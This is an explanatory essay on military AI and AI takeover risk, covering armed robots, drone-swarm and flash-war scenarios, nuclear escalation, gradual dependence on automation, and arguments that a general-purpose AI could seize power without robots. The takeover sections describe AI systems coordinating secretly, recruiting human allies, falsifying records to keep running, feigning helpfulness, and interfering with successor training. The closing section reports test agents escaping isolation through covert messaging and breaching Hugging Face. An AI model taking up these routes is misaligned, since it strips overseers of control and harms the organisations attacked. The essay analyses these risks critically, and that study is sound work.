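Phantom has so far carried cargo in a trial, but Foundation plans to arm it. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc wants the robot to use any weapon a person can, and Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* reports that it might carry weapons from 2027. Foundation promises that a human will keep the final decision on force, but its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that the robots would need to make fully autonomous decisions in some situations where time is short.

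### Libya, Iraq and South Africa

People often cite three older incidents when they argue about weapons acting on their own. The most famous took place in Libya in 2020, when forces of the government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, reported in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and said it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

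The panel had evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and regarded its transfer there as a breach of the embargo. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked in its autonomous mode, that one had picked out a person by itself, or that anyone had died as a result. Even the panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could describe an attack with a pilot in control. In May 2021, however, news outlets reported that a drone might have hunted people without human orders for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack without an operator pressing a button, although it had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities.

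The available evidence doesn't show whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya. Wreckage looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so settling this would probably take the drone's logs or testimony from the people who launched it. If the drone did attack by itself, it was working as its users had set it to.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and course, and can fire automatically or with a person's approval. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's equipment for identifying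 itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired without being able to easily check the wider air picture because the battery lacked its full communications equipment.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. This time the system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who commented on the drone story, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

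A 2005 review of the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that even a very unlikely error was bound to occur eventually with so many aircraft in the sky. The Patriot misidentified aircraft, and people either accepted the mistake or misunderstood what their own order would do. Nothing in the system worked against its crews, who could have switched it off at any time. The Tornado case shows that human approval may offer little protection when the person has a minute to decide and no independent information.

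The South African accident happened on October 12, 2007, during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatlha. An Oerlikon GDF-005, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels, jammed, then briefly went out of control, swinging round and firing along the line of guns beside it. It killed nine soldiers and wounded about 14. An army spokesman's early remark that the gun was computerised encouraged speculation about a software fault, and the technology magazine Wired ran a headline about a "robot cannon". In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, reported that an inquiry had blamed an undetected mechanical failure. On that account, the gun never selected the soldiers as targets, and the accident was similar to other failures of heavy machinery.

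### What a takeover would require

The table below lists five things that machines would need, at minimum, to take lasting control of a society by themselves. The middle column covers the weapons and supply robots in use at the end of 2026, along with the narrow software that guides them. A general-purpose AI might one day meet some of the requirements that these robots don't, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defence contractors already have partnerships with leading AI companies.

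| Requirement | What fielded systems have | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of its own | Instructions to follow a marked target or search for a type of object | Decide what to attack, where and why |
| Long-range planning | Route planning and navigation for a single mission, sometimes over more than 100 miles | Plan operations and decide what follows each attack |
| Coordination | Collision avoidance and sharing of targets in small groups; up to 25 drones in tests, by a maker's claim | Assemble the group, set its task and usually approve the targets |
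| Supply | Ground robots that carry ammunition and other loads over the last stretch to the front | Build, load, arm, charge and repair the machines, and drive most ground robots remotely |
| Resistance to shutdown | Some drones continue after losing their link, until they strike or run out of power; none is known to foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it | Can refuse to launch, charge or rearm them |

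## Could armed robots end human control without any general-purpose AI?

The armed robots now in use run on narrow software that does not plan beyond its mission, so if they ended human control, they would do it without seeking power. Researchers have described three ways this might happen. States could build enough drones for a single order to kill most of humanity. Automated forces could react to each other too quickly for anyone to stop a war. Or armies could come to depend so heavily on automated systems that they no longer dare to switch them off.

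### Enough drones to kill everyone

Many people first came across the idea of mass killing by small drones in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that the Future of Life Institute released in 2017. In the film, terrorists attack a university with drones that recognise individual people and kill them with a small explosive charge. The film has had several million views.

Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, replied with the article *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that engineers could build such a drone, but doubted that governments would mass-produce it to kill civilians, that people would find no defence, or that terrorists could get hold of large numbers. Max Tegmark and colleagues answered that states may well have reasons to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to stop, and that terrorists could obtain many of them. They disagree mostly about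 who would build and use these weapons.

The most extreme version is an attack that kills everyone on Earth. In 2018, Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* estimated that the drones for such an attack would cost $300 billion. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, assumed that each drone would destroy itself in killing one person, and used a price of about $30 per drone, which was then the price of the cheapest drones with a camera.

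Turchin thinks a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone could cost no more than $10. He considers that price achievable because mass production lowers costs. Under one formula he uses, making a thousand times as many units cuts the cost of each to about a seventh, which would bring a drone down to around $1.30.

These prices are for toys and don't include the cost of turning a toy into a weapon that can find a person by itself. Turchin calls the model oversimplified. It assumes that every drone succeeds, and it leaves out defences, the attacker's motive and delivery. A small drone can fly for only about ten minutes, so something has to carry it to within a kilometre or two of its victim, and Turchin expects the carriers to cost more than the drones. By his figures, a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so ten billion would weigh a million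 tonnes. The attacker would have to spread them over every inhabited part of the world before anyone intervened.

The Future of Life Institute essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* estimates a cost of $400 per death, which does allow for failures and delivery. At that price, killing 10 billion people would cost $4 trillion. With the same allowances, drones priced at $10 each would still cost $40 per death and $400 billion in total, four times Turchin's limit.

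But the essay's estimate is for a $40 million, city-scale attack. It compares this with a nuclear strike, and puts the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risk, checked this comparison and found estimates as low as $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18–53 million for a North Korean warhead. They conclude that drone swarms would be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Swarms might still appeal to a state that can't obtain nuclear material.

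Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could produce enough drones for a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several world regions. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that argument out of date, since Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year. If half of all drones killed someone, as the essay assumes, two million drones would kill a million people. However, people steer most of Ukraine's drones for the whole flight, so killing on that scale would require either a vast number of pilots or much more autonomy. Attackers would also still have to get the drones to their targets and past any defences.

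Turchin turns the usual objections into conditions that would all have to hold before drones became a global threat:

- **Price.** A drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- **Range.** Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly on larger carrier drones.
- **Defence.** Drones outnumber their targets and can get past whatever protects them.
- **Motive or mistake.** States build huge stocks during an arms race or world war, and a commander, a hacker or an error turns them on civilians.
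- **Timing.** Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives at least several years after good narrow software for small drones.

Defence is probably the most disputed of these. Turchin argues that high-quality protection is possible only for small groups and short periods, because most people can't stay in a basement for more than a few days. The fighting in Ukraine gives some support to both sides, because jamming brings down many drones but some get through by guiding themselves.

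The timing condition is different in kind, because drones would be just as lethal if superintelligence existed. Turchin includes it because superintelligence might arrive before anyone had built the swarms. Drone swarms could kill without general-purpose AI, but on his account they become a global threat only if the most advanced AI is slow to arrive.

He concludes that extinction by drones alone is possible but unlikely, and puts the probability at 1%. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he doesn't say what period it covers. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe that also involves nuclear or biological weapons. He notes that humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten.

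### Killing is not governing

Turchin also argues that an AI starting from scratch would need great intelligence to destroy humanity, because it would have to devise a weapon, get it built and overcome resistance. If states already had a standing force of billions of armed drones, people would have done most of that work in advance. The remaining instructions could be as short as "find a person, kill them and repeat", and a computer virus far less capable than a superintelligence could supply them. Turchin therefore thinks the distinction between a drone catastrophe and an AI catastrophe is disappearing.

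Turchin is right that an existing arsenal lowers the intelligence needed to cause a disaster. This is already true of nuclear weapons, which take far less intelligence to fire than to invent. But to find people, the drones would have to reach places their owners never meant them to go, search buildings and keep going for a long time. Turchin says that a serious threat would need drones able to operate alone for days to years. The ground robot that defended a Ukrainian intersection needed its crew every two days. A force with similar needs would stop when its batteries ran down, unless people kept charging it.

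Even a successful attack would not be a takeover, since the drones would have no instructions for governing survivors. Any survivors could begin to rebuild once the drones stopped working. An attack that killed everyone would end human control and be worse than most takeovers, but it would leave no society to control.

However, people could use mass killing to take power. According to the Future of Life Institute essay, drones, unlike nuclear weapons, would leave buildings and land usable, and they could select victims by ethnic group, language or uniform. This would make them more useful for seizing territory. The people who sent the drones would then be in control, which differs from machines ending human control by themselves.

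### Fighting that outruns people

A flash war would need far fewer drones. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, in which some American shares fell to as little as one cent and rebounded within minutes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute the crash partly to algorithmic trading, in which programs buy and sell by rules. If one program sells when a price falls, its sale pushes the price down further, which causes a second program to sell, and so on. The market can collapse even when each program works as its designers intended.

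Automated weapons could produce the same kind of feedback. Imagine two countries with drones and air defences on either side of a disputed coast:

1. Jamming disturbs the navigation of a northern patrol drone, and it drifts across the border.
2. The southern air-defence system classifies the drone as an attacker and shoots it down within seconds.
3. The northern system has permission to return fire at any radar that guides an attack, so its nearest drones strike the southern radar.
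4. The southern system responds to the loss of a radar by launching missiles at the base the drones came from.
5. Officers on both sides are still trying to understand the first alert when people start dying at the base. Each government now has evidence that the other attacked it.

Nobody in this example wanted a war, and no machine disobeyed. Better engineering might not solve the problem. The essay argues that commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Designers therefore have a reason to make weapons that improvise. They also have a reason to make them react faster than the enemy's, since a weapon that waits for a human to reconsider would be at a disadvantage.

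A flash war would be worse than a stock market crash in two respects. No referee could stop both armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone, and deaths can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel some trades. But a trade takes a fraction of a second, while a drone with a hundred miles to fly may leave officers time to telephone each other. The danger is therefore greatest where opposing forces are already close together or use fast missiles.

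There is no known example of a flash war. The Patriot accidents in Iraq come closest to the second step, since the system misidentified friendly aircraft, but no automated force on the other side fired back. Without a real example, writers sometimes cite evidence about language models. Grey and Segerie write that studies of "military AI systems" found them more aggressive than human strategists. The experiment they cite, by Rivera and colleagues, used five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, according to Fujimoto and Benz. The models played national leaders in a simulation and chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, though most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. That is a reason not to put a chatbot in command, but it is weak evidence about how narrow software on a drone would behave.

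A government would also find it exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if a rival mistook its AI's accident for aggression, according to a warning from the AI policy expert Chris Meserole that Fujimoto and Benz report. Governments normally clear up misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. If nobody can explain why the system fired, its owner can't convincingly promise that it won't fire again.

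The loss of control in a flash war would be short, because the drones and missiles would run out and only people could decide to send more. A long war might follow, but people would be running it, probably acting on false beliefs about who started it.

### Nuclear weapons

That reassurance is much weaker if the first few minutes include a nuclear launch. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future, but that AI in or around nuclear forces has a significantly higher potential to do so. One reason is that nuclear weapons are already so destructive that AI could be dangerous just by making their use more likely. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone.

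Maas and colleagues describe six ways this could happen:

- A state could let software authorise launches or choose nuclear targets. Few states seem interested, and senior American defence officials say they will keep a human involved.
- AI could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to think. Even a false belief about a rival's AI could have this effect.
- AI could fail in a supporting system, such as an electricity grid or a source of intelligence.
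- AI-generated disinformation could mislead the people making decisions.
- Hackers using AI could attack nuclear command systems, or seem to be doing so.
- Autonomous naval drones could track the submarines a country relies on for retaliation. Its enemy might then think a first strike could succeed.

None of these requires armed robots. Even the drones that track submarines could be unarmed, since finding a submarine would be enough to frighten its owner. The nuclear danger is therefore a better reason to treat military AI as a serious risk than to single out armed robots.

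Not every path to nuclear war involves losing control, either. A government that deliberately strikes first still controls its weapons. Maas and colleagues separate intentional escalation, in which a state attacks because it sees an advantage, from three unintentional kinds. Leaders may act on wrong information, a third party may provoke two others into fighting, or a launch may happen without a proper decision.

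The late Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch its nuclear weapons, without anything like modern AI. During a crisis, officers could switch on a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal with only a few human operators involved.

People have also stopped errors that an automatic system might have passed on. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to notify his leaders but judged the warning to be false. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI systems could allow this kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build them if they couldn't. Petrov's case shows that a person who can distrust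 the machine is a safeguard that automation may remove. It does not show that war would otherwise have followed, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do.

### Would robot armies make war more likely?

Autonomous weapons might also make deliberate wars more common. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments face less opposition at home when fewer of their own soldiers die. A strong country could then invade a weak one with little political backlash. The weak country, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two strong countries might be more willing to risk a small clash, which could escalate.

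This argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI or a malfunction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They argue that more capable weapons make the problem worse because they can replace more soldiers. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if deaths per war halved but the number of wars tripled, total deaths would rise by half.

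The Future of Life Institute essay makes a similar comparison for nuclear war. Suppose a conventional war would kill *H* soldiers and has a probability *p* of growing into a nuclear war that kills *N* people. Replacing the soldiers with robots saves *H* lives but raises the probability of nuclear war to *p′*. On average, the change costs more lives than it saves if

(*p′* − *p*) × *N* > *H*.

If a war would kill 20,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising the chance of nuclear war by one in 50,000 is enough to cancel the benefit of sparing those soldiers. The essay also estimates the total risk, using a 0.5% to 20% chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades and a death toll of 1 to 7 billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million.

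The arithmetic shows how much a small increase would matter, but the increase is an assumption. Robots could also make some crises easier to end, because a government that has lost only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if a pilot had been aboard, and he called off a retaliatory strike.

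Countries may be more willing to start conflicts when they can use autonomous systems. Grey and Segerie write that "studies suggest" this, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whom they cite in that passage, argue from political incentives and did not measure whether such countries start more wars. The argument is plausible, especially for attacks on countries that can't hit back. The size of the effect is unknown, but whatever it is, governments would still be choosing to fight.

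### Dependence, one decision at a time

Mass killing and flash war would be sudden, but people could also give up control over many years, with nobody dying at the moment they lost it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this process first in business. A company that doesn't use AI falls behind one that does. As more companies adopt it, work speeds up, and people need still more AI to keep pace. Meanwhile, they lose the skills to do the work themselves. Eventually, switching the systems off would do as much damage as switching off the power grid.

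Armies face even stronger pressure to automate, since falling behind could mean losing a war. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to conclude that automated systems are faster and perhaps cheaper than those under human control, and that refusing to adopt them would look irresponsible. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that humans can lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without any machine seizing it.

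An air-defence force, for example, could hand firing decisions to software in steps. At first, the software detects incoming aircraft and an officer decides whether to fire. Attacks then become faster, so the officer has only seconds to decide and approves almost everything the software recommends. Since this approval now adds little except delay, the force lets the system fire by itself under certain conditions. Later it stops training officers to do the job by hand, and buys missiles and radars that only the software can coordinate. To restore human decisions, a new government would have to retrain officers and replace much of the equipment, leaving the country poorly defended in the meantime.

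Some armies may already have taken the early steps. According to reports that Grey and Segerie cite, an Israeli system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers still chose the score above which the system could mark a person as a target, but that choice applied to thousands of people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly warn that a "human in the loop" is increasingly someone who presses a button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why.

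Maas and colleagues give reasons to expect slower change. They expect militaries to use AI mostly for jobs such as logistics and training in the near term, and they think organisational resistance and caution after accidents could slow adoption. Ukraine shows that a country fighting for survival can adopt machines very quickly. But its army depends mainly on drones that people steer, so it has come to rely on machines mostly without letting them decide.

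A country can depend on a system without losing control of it. Modern countries can't do without electricity, but engineers can still repair the grid, extend it and change how it runs. Similarly, an army that can't safely switch off its air defences still controls them if its officers can change what the defences shoot at and correct the system's mistakes. The army loses control when its officers no longer understand the system well enough to correct it, or when their corrections come too late to matter.

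Fujimoto and Benz say that small losses of control might go undetected until humans have already ceded their authority, and that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition. They suggest that researchers could look for the decline by tracking the same systems over a long period. An army could, for instance, record how often its officers overrule the software and how much time they have to do it. A drop in overrulings, though, could mean either that the officers have stopped thinking for themselves or that the software has improved.

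Rivalry between countries makes the gradual loss of human control hard to reverse. Two countries might both prefer to keep people in charge, but the one that withdraws its automated systems first is vulnerable until the other does the same. Fujimoto and Benz conclude from this that each country might do well to insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons. A country could want this without trusting the enemy's officers, as long as it feared them less than an automated system that pursues military objectives without compassion.

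Of the possibilities that need no power-seeking machine, dependence on automation is the most likely to cause a lasting loss of human control over a society that survives. It is doubtful that narrow software could take dependence that far. Narrow systems could leave a country unable to defend its airspace without automation, but they can't decide whom to fight, when to make peace or how to spend the budget. Hendrycks and colleagues describe later stages in which AI runs complex projects, supervises whole departments and manages supply chains too large for any person to follow, all of which would take general-purpose AI. With narrow systems alone, people might lose the ability to switch off part of their arsenal while still governing their country.

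## How could a general-purpose AI take over without a robot body?

Unlike narrow software, a general-purpose AI might be able to decide how to run a country, and some researchers think it could seize power without any robots. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a detailed case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about a similar number of AI systems in data centres.

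Arguments of this kind usually have five steps:

1. The AI acts through networks, doing whatever a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. It earns or steals money and rents more computing power, which lets it run more copies of itself.
3. It persuades, pays, tricks or threatens people into doing what it can't do.
4. It makes sure that nobody can switch it off.
5. It gains enough force to defeat anyone who still resists.

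In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and asks who would win. He doesn't try to show that AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. He concludes that they could win even if none of them were much more capable than a skilled human. By winning, he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

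### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could immediately run several hundred million copies of it. "Human-level" here means the AI can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do from a computer.

The estimate is so high because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives

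10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure and changing nothing else would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all of her central assumptions would increase the number, but the AI would arrive later. He also admits that he simplifies the report by treating it as a description of one system trained in one go. Even 30 million skilled workers with a common purpose would be a formidable force.

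He expects the number of copies to grow. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks this might quickly lead to billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

But income might not grow as fast as the number of workers. Karnofsky often mentions trading in financial markets as a source of money, but traders profit largely from other people's mistakes, and millions of equally skilled traders would soon compete those profits away. In research, some of the copies would have to wait for people to finish physical work, because a new drug needs laboratory work and clinical trials, and a new machine needs a factory. The AI systems could still become very rich, but probably more slowly than the number of copies suggests.

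### Would the copies work together?

Three hundred million AI workers would pose this kind of threat only if most of them joined the takeover attempt. Copies of one model share their training, but they would have different instructions, tasks and information. Models from rival companies would have even less in common.

Karnofsky says little about how AI systems would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He considers whether many companies and governments with their own AI would keep each other in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if AI systems shared goals that differed from people's and were willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems compared with humans. But his reply depends on AI systems cooperating with each other, which critics doubt. If half of them defended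 people, their strength would add to the human side's.

Recruiting other AI systems would also be risky for a rogue model. Suppose it approaches other models one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 approaches, and less than 1% after 500. This calculation assumes that the models respond independently, so it overstates the chance of a report if they are copies that tend to react alike. Defenders would therefore be safer relying on several different models than on many copies of one.

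In July 2025, Karnofsky himself guessed in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that many of the obstacles to a takeover, perhaps the main ones, would involve getting AI systems at different companies to work together. He also suggested that responsible companies could use their own AI to detect and counter rogue systems. He had recently joined Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder, and he said he was not a neutral party.

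In his later view, takeover is still possible. He said people would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even if the systems had different reasons. But he thought it might be possible to make takeover very hard, or basically impossible, while AI was still at roughly human level. The large number of copies could help, because a few months of work by human-level AI might amount to millions of person-years, some of which could go into making later systems safe.

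### Finding people to do the physical work

An AI without a body needs someone else to sign for a delivery, plug in a server or mix chemicals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think this would be easy to arrange. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a web page that accompanies the book, compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or ask them for help.

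Yudkowsky and Soares give some early examples of AI influencing people without a body. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back.

These cases show that AI can draw crowds and inspire loyalty, sometimes without trying to. But going to a parade takes little effort, and complaining to a company carries no risk. Nobody in these examples broke the law or acted against their own interests for an AI. The crime bosses had usually built their organisations before they went to prison, and their followers knew that people who disobeyed were punished.

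An AI could get physical work done more easily by paying people than by persuading them to support a takeover. A courier can deliver a parcel without supporting the takeover or knowing about it. The AI could also split a suspicious project into ordinary jobs and give each to a different contractor. This would work less well for large projects, because banks, suppliers and building inspectors ask questions, and someone has to combine the contractors' work.

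In Karnofsky's essay, the AI relies on a smaller number of committed allies. It could offer them valuable inventions or promise to treat them well after it won, and it could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would look like human business to the authorities.

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky was sceptical that AI could persuade strangers to do whatever it wanted. He argued that a million extra persuasion experts would achieve very little, whereas the same number of extra scientists would speed up a scientific field. His evidence was research on political campaigns, which spend heavily and change few votes. That research measures what human campaigners can do, so it is only a rough guide to what AI could do. He worried more about people becoming completely loyal to an AI companion. If 1% or 10%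 of the population did, that AI would have allies when it needed them.

### Staying switched on

People could try to stop a rogue AI by shutting down the data centres it runs on. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems would find a way around it. They would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run servers and make plans without interference.

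He describes several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. Human allies might own the site. The systems might stay on their developer's servers and falsify the records so that managers thought they were working on profitable projects. They might also make a deal with a government, or defend a piece of land with military equipment that people had already put under their control. Once a headquarters had grown strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

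Limiting the number of AI systems might not prevent a takeover. If people ran human-level AI on only a few machines, most of the world's computing power would be available to any copy that escaped. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark. An escaped AI could hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, then find human allies and rent more server space in their names. To outsiders, the operation might look like a small investment firm.

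None of these arrangements would make the AI self-sufficient, but they would make it hard for people to find and switch off every copy.

### Would anyone notice in time?

A takeover with this many steps offers many chances to catch it. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that people would probably see some warning signs, but that these might not be enough. He compared this to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but where people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

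By 2025 he worried instead that there might be no signs at all. He suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power would be to do nothing suspicious, and to be helpful and honest while people gave it more responsibility and made it more capable. By the time it acted, it would be writing nearly everyone's software, and people would have learned to trust it.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that AI companies often replace their models, so a model that waits may be replaced by one with different goals. Karnofsky agreed that this would create a deadline. The AI might respond by secretly interfering with the training of later models to make them more like itself. He noted that to do this, it would in some ways have to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its creator wants), which human researchers haven't solved.

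An early attack would probably be a mistake for such an AI. Karnofsky called releasing a biological weapon one of the worst strategies available to it, unless the weapon was far more destructive than any known pandemic. An ordinary pandemic would make people furious and alert without putting the AI in charge, and they could still slow AI development or shut the system off.

This gives people some protection, since an AI that acts too early exposes itself. But people would also have to realise that an AI was responsible. Many business customers have agreements under which the AI company deletes every record of what the AI did. If an AI caused a disaster through a customer's account, Karnofsky said, investigators might blame the customer or never find out what happened. The companies could easily keep these records, but they delete them because customers want privacy.

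### Overwhelming numbers or superhuman ability

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems gain decisive force the way a large country might. They could build or buy military equipment, infiltrate enough computers to disable other people's weapons, or develop new weapons. Each option takes a lot of work, which is why the scenario involves so many copies of the AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on the AI's ability instead. They think an AI far more intelligent than people might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory to take over. It could use robots by hacking them or persuading their owners, but in their account it wouldn't need them. A single superhuman system might also avoid the coordination problem, since it wouldn't have to persuade millions of others to join it.

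The two versions have different weaknesses. Hundreds of millions of copies need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and the copies have to keep a secret among themselves. The superhuman version has fewer steps that could go wrong, but it depends on abilities that nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares can't describe exactly how a much more intelligent opponent would win, just as a beginner at chess can't predict how a grandmaster will beat him. That is a fair reason for the missing detail, but it leaves anyone who doubts that intelligence can overcome every practical obstacle without a specific plan to examine.

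The scenario with human-level AI is therefore more useful for comparing risks, because people can check its assumptions one at a time. If that scenario fails at some step, such as coordination, a superhuman AI might still succeed, but only if greater intelligence helps with that obstacle. Greater intelligence would surely help an AI hide from investigators, but it is less clear that it would make a laboratory experiment finish sooner.

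### Software as a weapon

A government might also deliberately build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that two groups of researchers pay too little attention to such agents. In their view, AI safety researchers mostly discuss superintelligence and are vague about how it would do damage, while military ethicists concentrate on physical weapons and on who is responsible when a machine kills.

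Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue armed robot to an industrial accident, because a drone that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself. They concede that an AI in one data centre is as fragile as one drone. But if it spread copies and fragments of itself across many networks, defenders would have to find them all and could never be certain they had.

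Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government, much as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy these agents before testing them properly. An agent might then attack the wrong country, or keep attacking after its owners ordered it to stop.

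Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- Critics say that AI agents are too unreliable to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for software to understand than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. In 2017 two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt.
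- Large AI models might be too big to move around unnoticed. But thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from well-funded organisations without anyone detecting it in time.
- States could agree to ban such agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors would struggle to verify that a country had none.

The first reply is only partly convincing. WannaCry and NotPetya show that simple software can spread and do great damage, but not that an AI agent could choose targets sensibly for months. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there was no public evidence of anyone deploying such an agent, that reliable planning was the weakest part of the technology, and that a model scattered across distant computers would run slowly.

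They make a good case that software could lead to loss of control without robots or superintelligence, but a weaker case that it could lead to takeover. An agent that blacked out a country would cut the power to many of the computers it was running on, and it would have no obvious way to govern the population. It would be more dangerous as a tool in a larger plan, whether a government's or another AI's. Some remedies are old-fashioned, such as keeping paper records and making sure that staff can run a waterworks by hand.

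### The breach of Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations without permission several times. These break-ins are the first substantial evidence about some of the steps above.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for each other and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part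 in the attack on Hugging Face.

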